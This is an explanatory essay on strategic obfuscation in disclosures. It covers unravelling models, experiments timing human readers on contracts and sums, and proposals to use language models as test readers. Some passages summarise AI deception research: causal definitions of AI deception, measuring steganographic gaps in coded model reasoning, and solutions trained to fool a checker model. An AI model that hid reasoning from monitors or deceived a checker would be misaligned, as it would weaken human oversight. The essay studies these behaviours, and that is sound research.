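Suppose buyers can see at a glance whether documents are plain or hard, and sellers can charge more for products that buyers value more. If good and bad sellers all write hard documents, each product is worth 1 to a buyer. A good seller can show that its product is worth 6 by writing plainly, so every good seller will. Only bad sellers are left writing hard documents, and buyers who realise this will refuse to buy from them. With more than two grades of quality, the best sellers switch first, which lowers the average quality of those who remain and gives the next best a reason to switch. Economists call this *unravelling*.

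Unravelling is less certain if the price is fixed. Good sellers then lose nothing by writing hard documents as long as buyers buy blind. But if more than a third of the good sellers write plainly for some other reason, fewer than 40% of the hard documents come from good sellers. Buyers then stop buying blind, so the remaining good sellers have to write plainly too.

When unravelling is complete, the buyer can tell from the ciphertext that the product is bad without reading it, so there is no deception under Sobel's definition. But this requires the buyer to notice that the document is hard to read and to know that an easier one was possible. The borrower who multiplies 1% by twenty-four months doesn't notice any difficulty. Linhares and Monte note in their review of earlier work that people also obfuscate in laboratory experiments.

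Unravelling also requires good sellers to be able to write plainly. Suppose that some good products can't be explained simply, and buyers can't tell which. If at least two-thirds of good sellers have such products, at least 40% of hard documents come from good sellers. Buyers will then buy without knowing the quality, and every bad seller can pass as a good one. Irreducible complexity can therefore make obfuscation profitable as well as hard to prove.

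### Why good senders may be hard to read

In several models, difficulty has both honest and dishonest uses. In *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, a manager can send a simple message, a complex one that tells experts more, or a complex one padded with irrelevant detail. All investors can see whether a message is complex, but only sophisticated investors can decode a complex one. The manager sends the informative complex message when the news is very good, the simple one when it is middling, and the padded one when it is very bad.

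The paper reports this pattern in quarterly data from 1994 to 2019. Announcements that moved share prices sharply up or down had more complex text than those that moved prices less, although the average Fog scores differed by only a fraction of a point. The model always has an equilibrium in which simple messages are, on average, bad news, and sometimes has another in which they are good news. So a rule such as "distrust anything complicated" may be wrong even when everyone is rational.

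Bertomeu (2023), in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, objects that this model needs at least five finely tuned parameters and that its more robust equilibrium wrongly predicts that markets welcome complexity. Bertomeu offers a version with one parameter. The firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager can truthfully say that it is above average, publish a detailed report that investors decode with probability q, or publish something that nobody can decode.

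If q is 3/4, managers with values below 1/2 obfuscate, those between 1/2 and 2/3 send the simple message, and those above 2/3 publish detailed reports. Investors can't tell obfuscation from a detailed report they failed to decode. One in seven of the documents they can't decode is an honest report, so they value the firm behind such a document at 0.33. The obfuscating firms are worth 0.25 on average, so they gain an average of 0.08 at the expense of firms whose honest reports weren't decoded, which are worth 0.83 on average. Simple messages are good news in this version, and they become rarer as investors get better at decoding.

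Even sellers of good products may prefer documents that are hard to read. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) studies a designer who privately chooses a product's quality and complexity, and a buyer who can never learn the quality perfectly. Suppose that buyers misread even plain documents one time in ten and don't try to read very hard ones. If buyers would buy without reading, a good seller sells to 90% of them with plain documents and to all of them with hard ones, and so may choose hard documents to avoid being misread. If buyers wouldn't buy without reading, a bad seller sells to 10% of them with plain documents and to none with hard ones, and so may choose plain documents in the hope of being misread.

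In Asriyan and colleagues' full model, stronger demand makes products worse and more complex. When the designer's interests are closer to the buyer's, products become more complex but better, because buyers trust the designer more and rely less on their own reading. More competition makes products simpler and better. If plain writing could make quality perfectly clear, only good, simple products would remain. A seller with a good product can still fit the working definition of obfuscation, since it makes information harder to extract to keep the buyer from checking, but the buyer ends up with a product they wanted.

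Competition can also help readers with limited attention. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, give the example of a doctor who must choose between two drugs but can't read all the research. Earlier work had shown that a single sender does best by limiting what such a reader can learn. When two senders compete and learning takes enough effort, there is an equilibrium in which both provide all the information the reader would want. In that equilibrium, the doctor intends to study only one drug, so a company that holds information back gains nothing, because the doctor can study the other drug instead and choose just as well.

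Sometimes a reader's limits lead senders to disclose more. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, study firms that pay a fixed cost to disclose their value, for example because rivals will use the information. Investors then see the value with random error. If they saw it perfectly, firms with poor values would stay silent. With error, investors may mistake a poor firm that discloses for a better one, so more firms disclose, and if the cost is small enough, all of them do. At higher costs there can be two equilibria. In the one with more disclosure, a higher cost makes even more firms disclose, because only the worst stay silent and investors value silent firms so low that disclosing is worth the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain why firms widely buy expensive and unreliable ratings of their environmental and social record. In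 this model the error comes from the investors, and firms don't choose it.

### Penalising false words or false beliefs

A regulator who can't observe motives can penalise untrue statements, misled readers, or both. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows that these penalties have opposing effects. In its model, the sender wants the reader to think well of it, and knows both the truth and a random quirk of the language that makes the literally correct report too high or too low. The sender incurs a *lying cost* that grows with the distance between its report and the literally correct one, and a *deception cost* that grows with the distance between what the reader believes afterwards and what the sender knows.

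Suppose the sender knows the truth exactly and the quirks of language vary as much as the truth does. With a weight of 1 on lying and 4 on deception, Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations give reports that are too high by 0.81 standard deviations on average. The reader expects this, corrects for it, and can account for 95% of the variation in the truth. If the weight on lying rises to 4, the average exaggeration falls to 0.15, but the reader can account for only 72%, because a sender who has to stick to the literal wording passes on its quirks, which the reader can't correct for.

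A lying cost would not apply to the page-eleven terms, because they are literally true. A deception cost would apply, but the reader in this model works out exactly how much the sender exaggerates. A borrower with two minutes to read can't do this, so the exaggeration that a deception cost encourages would mislead them.

### Intent or effect

These definitions disagree largely about whether deception requires intent. The best argument for looking only at effects is that the borrower loses the same money whatever the lender had in mind. It isn't even clear that some senders have motives, and Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give this as a reason for defining deception by AI systems without mentioning beliefs or intentions. They say a sender has an incentive to deceive if it gains from influencing the target's decision, and if letting the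 target observe the fact directly would remove that influence and change the decision. This covers withholding information and even denying someone access to information that the sender doesn't have, as the seller does when it formats its documents before knowing the quality.

Some harmful difficulty may also arise without anyone intending it. Frey and Ethayarajh define their nudges by outcome because sellers may imitate listings that sell well without knowing why they do. This possibility matters when interpreting the increase in machine-usable information on Etsy. A phone company could likewise end up with confusing terms by keeping whatever wording goes with higher sales.

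The best argument for requiring intent is that a definition based only on effects can class honest senders as deceptive. Suppose a pension scheme publishes the clearest possible guide because it wants its members to understand their tax, and some members still choose wrongly. The scheme influences them only by informing them, and they would choose differently if they could observe the tax directly, so the scheme meets Ward and colleagues' conditions for an incentive to deceive. Sobel's definition avoids this problem by comparing the guide only with other messages the scheme could have sent, but it still classes a doctor who softens a diagnosis to spare a patient as deceptive.

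Preventing influence altogether can also prevent useful communication. Sahbane and colleagues tested a training method that removes a sender's ability to affect the other player's decision. In the war game, this produced honest behaviour. In a game where the sender could earn points only by telling the other player something useful, the sender learned nothing. Their alternative checks each new policy for deception and rejects those that fail. It kept the honest communication, but it tested every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

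The intention test from structural causal games suggests a way to look for intent without reading the lender's emails. Suppose the borrower were certain to sign whatever the contract looked like. If the lender would then accept a plain sentence in place of page eleven, it chose the wording for its effect on the borrower's decision. If it would still object, perhaps because a regulator prescribes the wording, it had another reason. After signing, the borrower's decision can no longer change, so a plain total on the statement a lender then sends is useful evidence of intent, like the phone company's internal table of exit fees.

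Combining this test with Sobel's comparison gives a definition that works for a limited reader. A sender obfuscates a fact with a true message if all of these hold:

1. The message determines the fact, but a reader with the stated methods and budget doesn't get it.
2. The sender could have sent another message that would have left that reader with more accurate beliefs.
3. The sender wouldn't have minded sending that message if the reader's decision had been guaranteed.

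These conditions exclude the unlucky honest manager and the pension scheme. They cover Asriyan and colleagues' good seller, who would have written plainly if the sale had been certain. They also cover a company that seals its bid in a time-lock puzzle so that rivals can't respond to it, which few people would call deception. To define deception rather than obfuscation, we would have to add that the reader either thinks they have been told the fact or was entitled to be told it.

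## Measuring extraction cost with human readers

A critic can check two parts of that definition by experiment: that the reader doesn't get the fact within the budget, and that another message would have left them better informed. The critic gives people both messages and a time limit, then counts the right answers.

### Setting up the trial

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the phone company's terms hide the exit fee. It can compare the original terms with the editor's one-page rewrite.

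The regulator chooses an open-ended question, such as "What would it cost you to leave after fourteen months?" It then sets several time limits, some shorter and some longer than the time it thinks customers have, and randomly assigns each participant one text and one limit. If people chose their own time, those who found the text hardest would take longest, and extra time would seem to cause mistakes. Participants earn money for a right answer, so they have a reason to try. Another group answers without seeing any terms, to show how many people would guess the fee.

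With 100 people in each group, the results might look like this:

| Time limit | Right answers, original | Right answers, rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 15% | 50% |
| 12 minutes | 25% | 80% |
| 24 minutes | 50% | 90% |
| 40 minutes | 80% | 95% |

The regulator can plot these as two curves of accuracy against time. The difference in time at equal accuracy measures the excess extraction cost. If the standard is that 80% of readers get the fee right, the original takes 40 minutes and the rewrite takes 12, so at least 28 minutes is excess. The difference in accuracy at equal times measures how much that excess conceals. If customers spend 24 minutes reading, the rewrite would have informed another 40 in every 100.

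Chance typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by up to 7 points, so a 40-point gap can be treated as real, but a 5-point gap could be chance. The eight groups need about 273 hours of people's time, which costs about £4,100 at £15 an hour, plus the prizes.

The regulator should also ask participants how sure they are, because customers who are confident of a wrong fee won't ask for help.

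### Twenty numbers instead of one

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the clearest possible message was. Their main sessions had 294 participants, all aged 25 or under, who each played 30 rounds in a laboratory at Harvard Business School.

In each round, a computer randomly paired people as sender and reader. It drew a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender chose only how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20, and the computer filled it with random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The sender couldn't lie or stay silent. If the secret number was 3, a one-number report would be "3", and a six-number report might be 7, −9, 4, −2, 8 and −5.

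The reader then had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. If they ran out of time, the computer guessed at random for them. Readers earned 110 points for an exact guess, 102 if they were off by one and 38 if they were off by five, and they lost 54 if they were off by nine. Senders' points depended only on the guess, and rose from −54 for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 10. Every 150 points were worth a dollar, on top of $5 for showing up.

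If readers were sceptical enough, unravelling would lead every sender with more than a 1 to send a single number. But senders used more than five numbers 57% of the time, and those with low numbers did so most often. Of the senders with a 1, 73% sent 15 or more numbers, while 80% of those with a 10 sent five or fewer. Senders with a 5 were split, with 39% sending 15 or more and 34% sending five or fewer.

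Longer reports took readers more time and led to larger errors:

| Numbers to add | Average time | Ran out of time | Average error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 seconds | 0.4% | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 18 seconds | 0% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 29 seconds | 1.9% | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| 15 | 37 seconds | 3.2% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 43 seconds | 9.8% | 1.28 | 0.66 |

The times exclude readers who hit the time limit, but the errors include the random guesses the computer made for them. Without those guesses, the overestimate for 20-number reports falls from 0.66 to 0.48. Readers whose secret number was 1 guessed 2.2 on average. The median guess was right for every secret number, so the overestimate came from a minority of readers with large errors, and a test based on the median guess would have passed these reports.

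Readers made some errors even when the report was a single number, so 0.24 is roughly the noise level in this experiment. Any trial needs an easy text like this one, because otherwise the regulator can't tell whether errors come from a difficult text or from careless or confused readers.

#### Why the excess is easy to see here

Economists who study earnings calls have to estimate how complex a manager's answer needed to be. Jin and colleagues didn't have to, because every sender could send the single number without penalty in every round, and no report could be easier to read. Readers needed about nine seconds for that simplest report, so about 34 of the 43 seconds they spent on a 20-number report were excess. The true excess was larger, because the slowest tenth of readers never finished.

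The sender's motive is also fairly clear, since only the reader's guess affected what the sender earned. Senders with a 2 made about 12 cents more per round than they would have if readers had known the number. But 9% of the senders with a 10 also sent 15 or more numbers, which could only hurt them. Jin and colleagues found that people who did this were somewhat more likely to misread simple reports when they were the reader, which suggests that a little of the excess came from confusion rather than obfuscation, even in a game that rewarded obfuscation.

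#### Thirty rounds of feedback

After every round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report, the guess and their own payoff. Senders with a 1 still wrote long reports, using 14.5 numbers on average in the first ten rounds and 16.0 in the last ten, while the average for senders with a 10 fell from 5.8 to 2.5. Readers improved slowly, and their average error on reports of 15 or more numbers fell from 1.27 to 1.00. In separate sessions where 66 people got no feedback, errors on the longest reports were about as large as in the main sessions.

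In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, senders could withhold the number instead of complicating it, and repeated feedback brought behaviour close to full disclosure. Those readers only had to learn what a sender's silence implied. A reader of a long report also has to learn how far to trust their own total.

### Knowing it's bad news and guessing high anyway

Jin and colleagues tested two explanations for the overestimates. A naive reader doesn't realise that long reports usually come from low numbers. An overconfident reader may realise this but trusts their own addition too much.

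To measure naivety, the experimenters asked all 294 participants after the last round what the secret number had averaged when reports contained 16 to 20 numbers. Only 12.6% gave an answer above the true average for their session. Most were too pessimistic, answering 2.5 on average when the truth was 3.6. Yet when readers faced such reports during the game, they guessed 4.2 on average. Most seem to have known that long reports were bad news but not to have used that knowledge when guessing. Having played the sender didn't help enough either. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) describes a similar split in a market experiment, where participants from the same pool were shrewd as sellers and naive as buyers.

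To measure overconfidence, the researchers asked 160 of the participants to add up four sets of 20 numbers, offered them $4 if a randomly chosen answer was right, and then asked how many they thought they had got right. A third (33.8%) guessed too high. Some of them were probably unlucky, since someone who gets three out of four sums right on average, and guesses three, will still get two or fewer right about 26% of the time. The totals are more reliable evidence. Overall, 72.5% thought they had got at least three right, and 63.8% actually did.

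A reader's overconfidence in their adding helps the sender even when the reader knows which senders tend to write long reports. Suppose a reader adds up a long report and gets 7. In the experiment, only about one in twenty reports with 15 or more numbers came from a sender whose secret number was 7. If the reader adds correctly half the time, and wrong totals are equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers, the chance that the secret number is 7 is 32%, and the payoffs make 5 the best guess. A reader who thinks they add correctly 95% of the time will put the chance at 90% and guess 7.

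Jin and colleagues modelled a reader to check how much of the pattern this could explain. The modelled reader knows how often each number is the true one when a report is long, makes as many mistakes as people did in the test, and allows for those mistakes. This reader would still overestimate the numbers 1 to 3 by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.77 in the experiment, because someone who misreads a 1 can only guess too high. Most of the overestimate for these low numbers can therefore be explained without bias.

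The biases matter more for middling numbers. For numbers from 4 to 7, the model reader underestimates by 0.18, while real readers overestimated by 0.10. Making 12.6% of readers naive hardly changes the prediction, but adding the overconfidence measured in the test changes it to an overestimate of 0.02. Adding overconfidence also improves the model's fit to individual guesses much more than adding naivety does. This overconfidence is why senders with middling numbers could profit from long reports, when a well-calibrated reader would have marked them down.

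Doubt, rather than overconfidence, could also explain the guesses in *Complex Disclosure*. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) reviews work by Enke and others showing, across more than 30 experiments, that people who are unsure tend to give answers closer to the middle of the range. The guesses fit this pattern, since readers' overestimates shrink steadily as the true number rises from 1 to 6 and turn into underestimates from 7 upwards. Someone who moves toward the middle out of doubt is the opposite of overconfident, so the best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask readers how sure they were of each guess.

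Jin and colleagues suggest another test, which is to offer readers a calculator at a price. Overconfident readers should undervalue it.

### One contract in two styles

A contract can't be reduced to a single number, so a trial of legal language has to compare it with the best rewrite available. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, began by comparing a large collection of contracts with other kinds of English, such as newspapers, film scripts and academic papers. Four features were much more common in contracts: rare words, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and *centre-embedded* clauses, which are inserted in the middle of a sentence.

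A loan contract might say, "If any charge (charges here including interest, arrangement fees and the costs listed in clause 9) falls due on a weekend, the borrower shall pay it on the next working day." The reader has to remember "any charge" through the whole list before finding out what happens to it. Putting the definition in its own sentence removes the interruption and keeps the meaning.

The researchers then gave people excerpts in the legal style and plain rewrites with the same meaning. The two experiments had 184 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*, a sceptical post on a contract-drafting blog. People remembered and understood less of the legal version, including people with a lot of reading experience. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports that non-lawyers typically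 recalled about 38% of the content in legalese and 45% to 50% in plain English.

MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that removing the embedded clauses helped readers most. Replacing rare words, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped, while passive verbs and capital letters made no difference to how hard the text was. Replacing "lessee" with "tenant" doesn't change the Fog index, because both words have two syllables.

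In an earlier study, *What did I sign?*, people with more reading experience understood contracts better but didn't remember more of them, and the legal style hurt experienced and inexperienced readers by similar amounts. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, attributes the difficulty largely to long interruptions within sentences that overload working memory, and less to a lack of legal knowledge. If that is right, much of the difficulty is unnecessary, because an editor can remove the interruptions without changing the law.

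#### Lawyers struggle too

The same team later gave the comprehension tasks to 105 US lawyers, who recalled about 45% of the legalese and over 50% of the plain version, according to MIT News. Non-lawyers reading plain English did about as well as lawyers reading legalese. Since the rewrite helped both groups, the original fails the test of presenting the information in the easiest form, at least as measured by recall.

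That test also requires the rewrite to answer the same questions as accurately. In a separate survey, more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable and better overall. Courts could disagree about enforceability, though, and Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* argues that flaws in the study's design make it misleading.

Unlike the regulator's chart, the recall figures give only the share of the content that people remembered from each version, not how many extra minutes the legal style took them. Recall is also an imperfect measure of extraction, because a borrower who forgets a clause can look it up again. Comprehension questions that people answer with the text in front of them are a better measure.

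#### Difficult writing without a motive

After the lawyers' study, the leading explanation for legalese was that lawyers copy old contracts and squeeze new conditions into existing sentences. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that contract lawyers rely heavily on templates. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested this explanation in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* by studying people who weren't lawyers.

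In one experiment, 200 Americans wrote either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about someone committing it. Half the time they got all the details at once, and half the time they wrote a draft first and then had to add more details. In another, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of it for foreign visitors. People used more embedded clauses when writing laws than when writing stories or descriptions, but editing a draft didn't lead to more of them than writing from scratch. Martínez and colleagues think people write this way to make a law sound authoritative, much as they would make a magic spell rhyme.

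None of these writers had anything to gain from confusing a reader. So a lender whose wording is needlessly hard to read could reasonably answer that people just think contracts should sound that way. That answer is less convincing for page eleven, where the difficulty comes from leaving out a sum.

### Scrambled code

*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also timed people reading deliberately scrambled code. Participants predicted what short programs would output, and the researchers recorded their answers and response times. Some programs were left unchanged. In others, the researchers renamed the variables, gave them misleading names (such as "discount" for a lender's fees), rearranged the order in which the steps run, or combined these changes.

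Scrambling generally made people slower and tended to make them less accurate. But more scrambling didn't always make them perform worse, and the pattern varied between programming languages. A critic therefore has to measure what readers get out of each disclosure, and can't rank disclosures by how much effort the sender put into complicating them. Experience with a language helped people read that language but carried over little to others, so describing a reader as "a programmer" is too vague for these measurements.

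The response times suggest that scrambled code shifted participants from quick guesses towards slower, more careful reasoning. Difficulty that readers notice can thus make them more wary, as it should in theory.

### Stakes and real contracts

How hard people try depends on what they stand to gain. A reader in *Complex Disclosure* whose guess was off by one lost 8 points, or about 5 cents, so some may have settled for a rough total. Effort also depends on the design of the task. Only 1.6% of those facing 15 or more numbers answered within eight seconds, compared with almost 40% of people in a similar task by Caplin and Martin (2016), which Jin and colleagues use for comparison. The fastest quarter of readers of long reports tended to guess in line with what they believed about such reports, so some of them may have relied on the length instead of the sum. A right answer from a reader who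 did so is weak evidence that the message was readable.

The regulator can test how much effort matters by running the trial with two prizes. If accuracy at 24 minutes rises sharply when the prize goes from £1 to £20, part of the failure was a lack of effort, and the regulator has to judge which prize is closer to what the exit fee is worth to a customer.

But large stakes don't guarantee good reading. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) of 23,894 employees choosing health plans that differed only in cost. Most chose a plan that was financially worse than another on the menu, and the extra spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Nobody timed or tested the employees, so the study can't distinguish those who misread the menu from those who barely looked at it.

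*Read But Not Understood?*, a *Virginia Law Review* article on homeowners' insurance, notes that most consumers accept standard contracts without trying to read them, and that diligent readers often struggle anyway. A trial that pays people to read a page measures only how well diligent readers do, so it underestimates how many customers will be left ignorant. But it may overestimate how hard the page is to understand, because people at home can use a calculator, ask a friend or take all evening.

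Adding up twenty numbers also differs from reading a contract. Participants knew what the question was, that the answer was in front of them and that the sender wanted them to guess high. A borrower may not know that there is anything to calculate, and may trust the lender. Jin and colleagues say that whether overconfidence also affects how people handle difficult or vague wording is still untested. They point to earlier evidence that people overrate their performance more on harder tasks, which suggests that the problem could be worse with contracts. An older experiment by Kalaycı and Potters (2011) is more like a shop in that buyers learned nothing about the sellers' incentives. Buyers made more mistakes and paid higher prices when the products were more complex, though they were also under strong time pressure.

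A lender or regulator can avoid many of these problems by running the trial on real customers. For example, a lender could randomly give half of its next 400 borrowers the usual contract and the other half one with the total interest on the first page. Just after each borrower signs, a clerk asks what the loan will cost. These borrowers have their own money at stake and can take the time and use the help they normally would. The difference in correct answers between the two groups shows how many borrowers the usual contract leaves uninformed.

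## Measuring extraction cost with language models as readers

Trials on people are slow and expensive. The regulator's test of the phone contract takes about 273 hours of participants' time, which costs £4,100. Suppose the regulator replaces each of the 800 participants with one run of a language model, and each run uses at most 20,000 tokens, including the contract. At £10 per million tokens, the trial would cost at most £160 and could finish the same day.

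Models have other advantages as readers. The regulator can set the budget exactly by stopping the model after a fixed number of tokens. The regulator can also test the same model on both the original and the rewrite at every budget, because the model starts afresh on each run. A person who has read the rewrite would already know the exit fee when they read the original. The regulator can also test weaker or stronger readers by switching models.

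When the model is the actual reader, for example a shopping agent choosing a phone contract for its user, the test directly measures how hard the text is for that reader. If the model stands in for a customer, the regulator also needs evidence that the same texts are hard for both.

### Checking the measure on scrambled text

Anwar and colleagues tested their steganographic gap, an insider's gain from a text minus an outsider's, on texts whose difficulty they controlled. They had the model Qwen2.5-14B write out its reasoning on school maths problems, exam questions and a puzzle about tracking coin flips. They then scrambled some of the words with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so "interest" becomes "vagrerfg". The insider got the plain text, the outsider got the scrambled version, and both had to answer without any reasoning of their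 own.

When the same model played both parts, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all words scrambled. With few words scrambled, the gap was negative when the outsider was a smaller model, which had more to gain from the text.

Rot13 doesn't change digits, so Anwar and colleagues wrote the numbers out as words for this test. When they left the digits in place, the gap stayed near zero for questions about the answer, however many words they scrambled. But it rose sharply when they asked whether the text contained a remark about being under evaluation, which they had inserted into some texts. Someone reading a loan contract scrambled this way could still find "1%" and "£10,000", but not a clause forbidding early repayment.

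In another test, code words stood for heads and tails. The researchers made the outsider reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning until it reached a set number of tokens. The gap narrowed as that number increased. The outsider also more often worked out what the code words meant, so the extra reasoning helped it decode them and not just guess better.

The number of unfamiliar words poorly predicted how much an outsider missed. Of two outsiders that each lacked two code words, one that knew neither of two missed 70% of the insider's gain, while one that knew two of four missed only 29%.

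The researchers also trained a small model to rewrite coded texts. They rewarded it for narrowing the gap and penalised it if the insider's answer changed, since it could otherwise close the gap by making the text useless to everyone. The trained model nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the outsider. This nearly automates the cheapest-presentation test, because each successful rewrite shows that a more usable form existed.

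The last test used a code that any capable reader could understand. In summaries of loan applications, a positive or negative tone revealed the lender's decision. The insider and the outsider each predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time, so the code hid nothing from the outsider. The normalised gap was −1 because the outsider started from a lower baseline and gained twice as much. When the researchers asked for the applicant's nationality instead, the gap was zero because neither reader could work it out. A gap of zero can therefore mean that both readers learned the fact or that neither did, so a tester should report each reader's gain along with the gap.

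### Six million product listings

Frey and Ethayarajh's study of Etsy applied the same kind of measure to texts that sellers had written for real customers. They collected about 1.06 million listings from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 5 million from after it, then worked on random samples in three steps:

1. GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, read each title and description and chose "select" or "pass". Its instructions were to select only exceptional items.
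2. The researchers kept equal numbers of selected and rejected listings from each period, so a reader without the text would face one bit of uncertainty.
3. For each period, they estimated the usable information about GPT-5-mini's choice by comparing two copies of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, one trained with the listings and one without. They scored the copies on about 20,000 listings that neither had seen in training.

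The listings had 0.645 bits of usable information about the choice before ChatGPT and 0.788 after it, a rise of 0.143 bits out of a possible 0.355. The rise means that GPT-5-mini's choices became easier to predict from the text, not that it preferred the later listings. Good listings may have become easier to select, poor ones easier to reject, or both.

The rise was between 0.096 and 0.166 bits when the researchers changed the model that made the choices or the one that predicted them. It was 0.117 bits after they controlled for price, reviews, ratings and discounts. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite the older listings added only 0.018 bits, so AI-assisted writing can't explain most of the rise. US drug labels, whose wording follows official templates, showed almost no change. The data are observational, so they don't show that ChatGPT caused the rise or that sellers were writing for AI agents.

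Frey and Ethayarajh tested whether people, too, could make better use of the later listings. They recruited 689 people online and kept the 525 who passed checks on their answers. Each participant read ten listings from before ChatGPT and ten from after it, and said whether each product appealed to them. Participants then estimated the chance that someone who had seen the listing and a few facts about them, such as their country, would predict their choice. By this measure, human-usable information fell by 0.015 bits (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.044 to a rise of 0.014).

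A regulator that had used models to stand in for Etsy's shoppers would therefore have concluded that listings had become much more informative, although they hadn't for the shoppers. But the survey is weaker evidence than the model test. It depends on people's own estimates of how predictable they are and assumes that, without the listings, their choices would have been equally hard to predict in both periods. Their estimates also gave the guesser the equivalent of about a 54% chance of being right, so the listings may have had little human-usable information to lose. And the survey measured how well listings predict taste, not whether readers could find a fact such as size or material.

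When models are the readers, the difficulty of a presentation is reflected in the cost of running them. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the choice included a default option as when it did not. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to such presentation, but even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run as at the minimal setting. According to the paper, users who economise on computation may be easier to influence.

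### Do models and people find the same texts hard?

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that language models might stand in for human readers when measuring extraction cost. The researchers trained a large model to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model could check. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct did so faster and more accurately. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard for people to follow.

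Training worked when the checker had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power, but produced poor legibility when it had a ten-thousandth as much or the same amount. Kirchner and colleagues also found that wrong solutions written to fool the checker became harder for people to spot, although they warn that this part of the human study had design flaws.

Later work has mostly compared how many tokens a reasoning model uses on a problem with how long people take. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that de Varda and colleagues (2025) found an average correlation of 0.57 within a type of task and 0.97 across seven types. The higher figure shows that the types of task that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. The within-type figure is more relevant to a regulator comparing two contracts, and a correlation of 0.57 accounts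 for only about a third of the variation.

Some of the match may also come from length, since longer problems take any reader more time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between an item's length and people's response time. Token counts still tracked response time after the researchers removed the effect of length. If length had explained the whole match, a regulator could have counted words instead. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found that one model, o4-mini, used more tokens on items that took people longer, but found no general match across models.

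Models also differ from people in what they do when they are stuck. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed results from three reasoning tasks. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, partly because some people gave up early. Models used about twice as many tokens on wrong answers as on right ones. The results for intuitive reasoning went in the same direction, while those for relational reasoning were mixed. A borrower who gives up on page eleven after two minutes has a short reading time and no answer, while a model may use its whole token budget. Accuracy at a fixed budget is therefore a safer comparison than the average number of tokens.

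A tester can also ask a model to rate how hard a text is. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) notes that such ratings often beat traditional formulas, but that difficulty depends on what the reader already knows. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models* (2025), two OpenAI models did better than people on several kinds of reading-comprehension question, and the difficulty estimates from one of them, o1, were bunched together. Such a rater could understate the difference between a confusing contract and a clear one.

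*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that language models are a poor guide to human reading unless researchers limit their long-term and short-term memory, which may far exceed people's. Another approach is to train a model on eye-tracking data to predict how long people look at each word. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) does this and uses the model to compare 496 human-written texts with AI rewrites. The model predicts reading time but not the effort of doing arithmetic, so it would probably rate the short sentences on page eleven as easy.

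### Running the test

Suppose the regulator wants to check twenty phone companies' contracts and can afford to test only six on people. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Prepare the contracts.** Write the questions and answers first. Then make twenty versions of each contract with different fees and an invented company name, so that the right answer varies.
2. **Choose the readers.** Use at least three models of different strengths, from different developers, and record the exact versions.
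3. **Ask without the contract.** Each model answers with a blank in place of the text, which shows how often it guesses right.
4. **Sweep the budget.** Run every version at several token limits, starting with an immediate answer. Enforce the limits directly, because Hu and Wang found that the effort setting on two open models acted as a ceiling and hardly changed how many tokens they used. Report the length of the contract as well, since reading it is part of the cost.
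5. **Test the best rewrite.** Have editors and models rewrite each contract, check that the rewrite answers every question correctly, and run it through the same steps.
6. **Compare with people.** Run the human trial on six of the twenty contracts, including some that the models found easy and some that they found hard.

For one contract and one model of middling strength, the results might look like this:

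| Tokens for reasoning | Right answers, original | Right answers, rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% |
| 250 | 20% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 95% |

The model needs 4,000 reasoning tokens to reach 80% on the original and 250 on the rewrite, so 94% of the tokens it uses on the original are excess. In the human trial, people needed 40 minutes for the original and 12 for the rewrite, so 70% of their time was excess. Tokens don't convert into minutes at a fixed rate, so the regulator shouldn't report the 94% as if it described customers.

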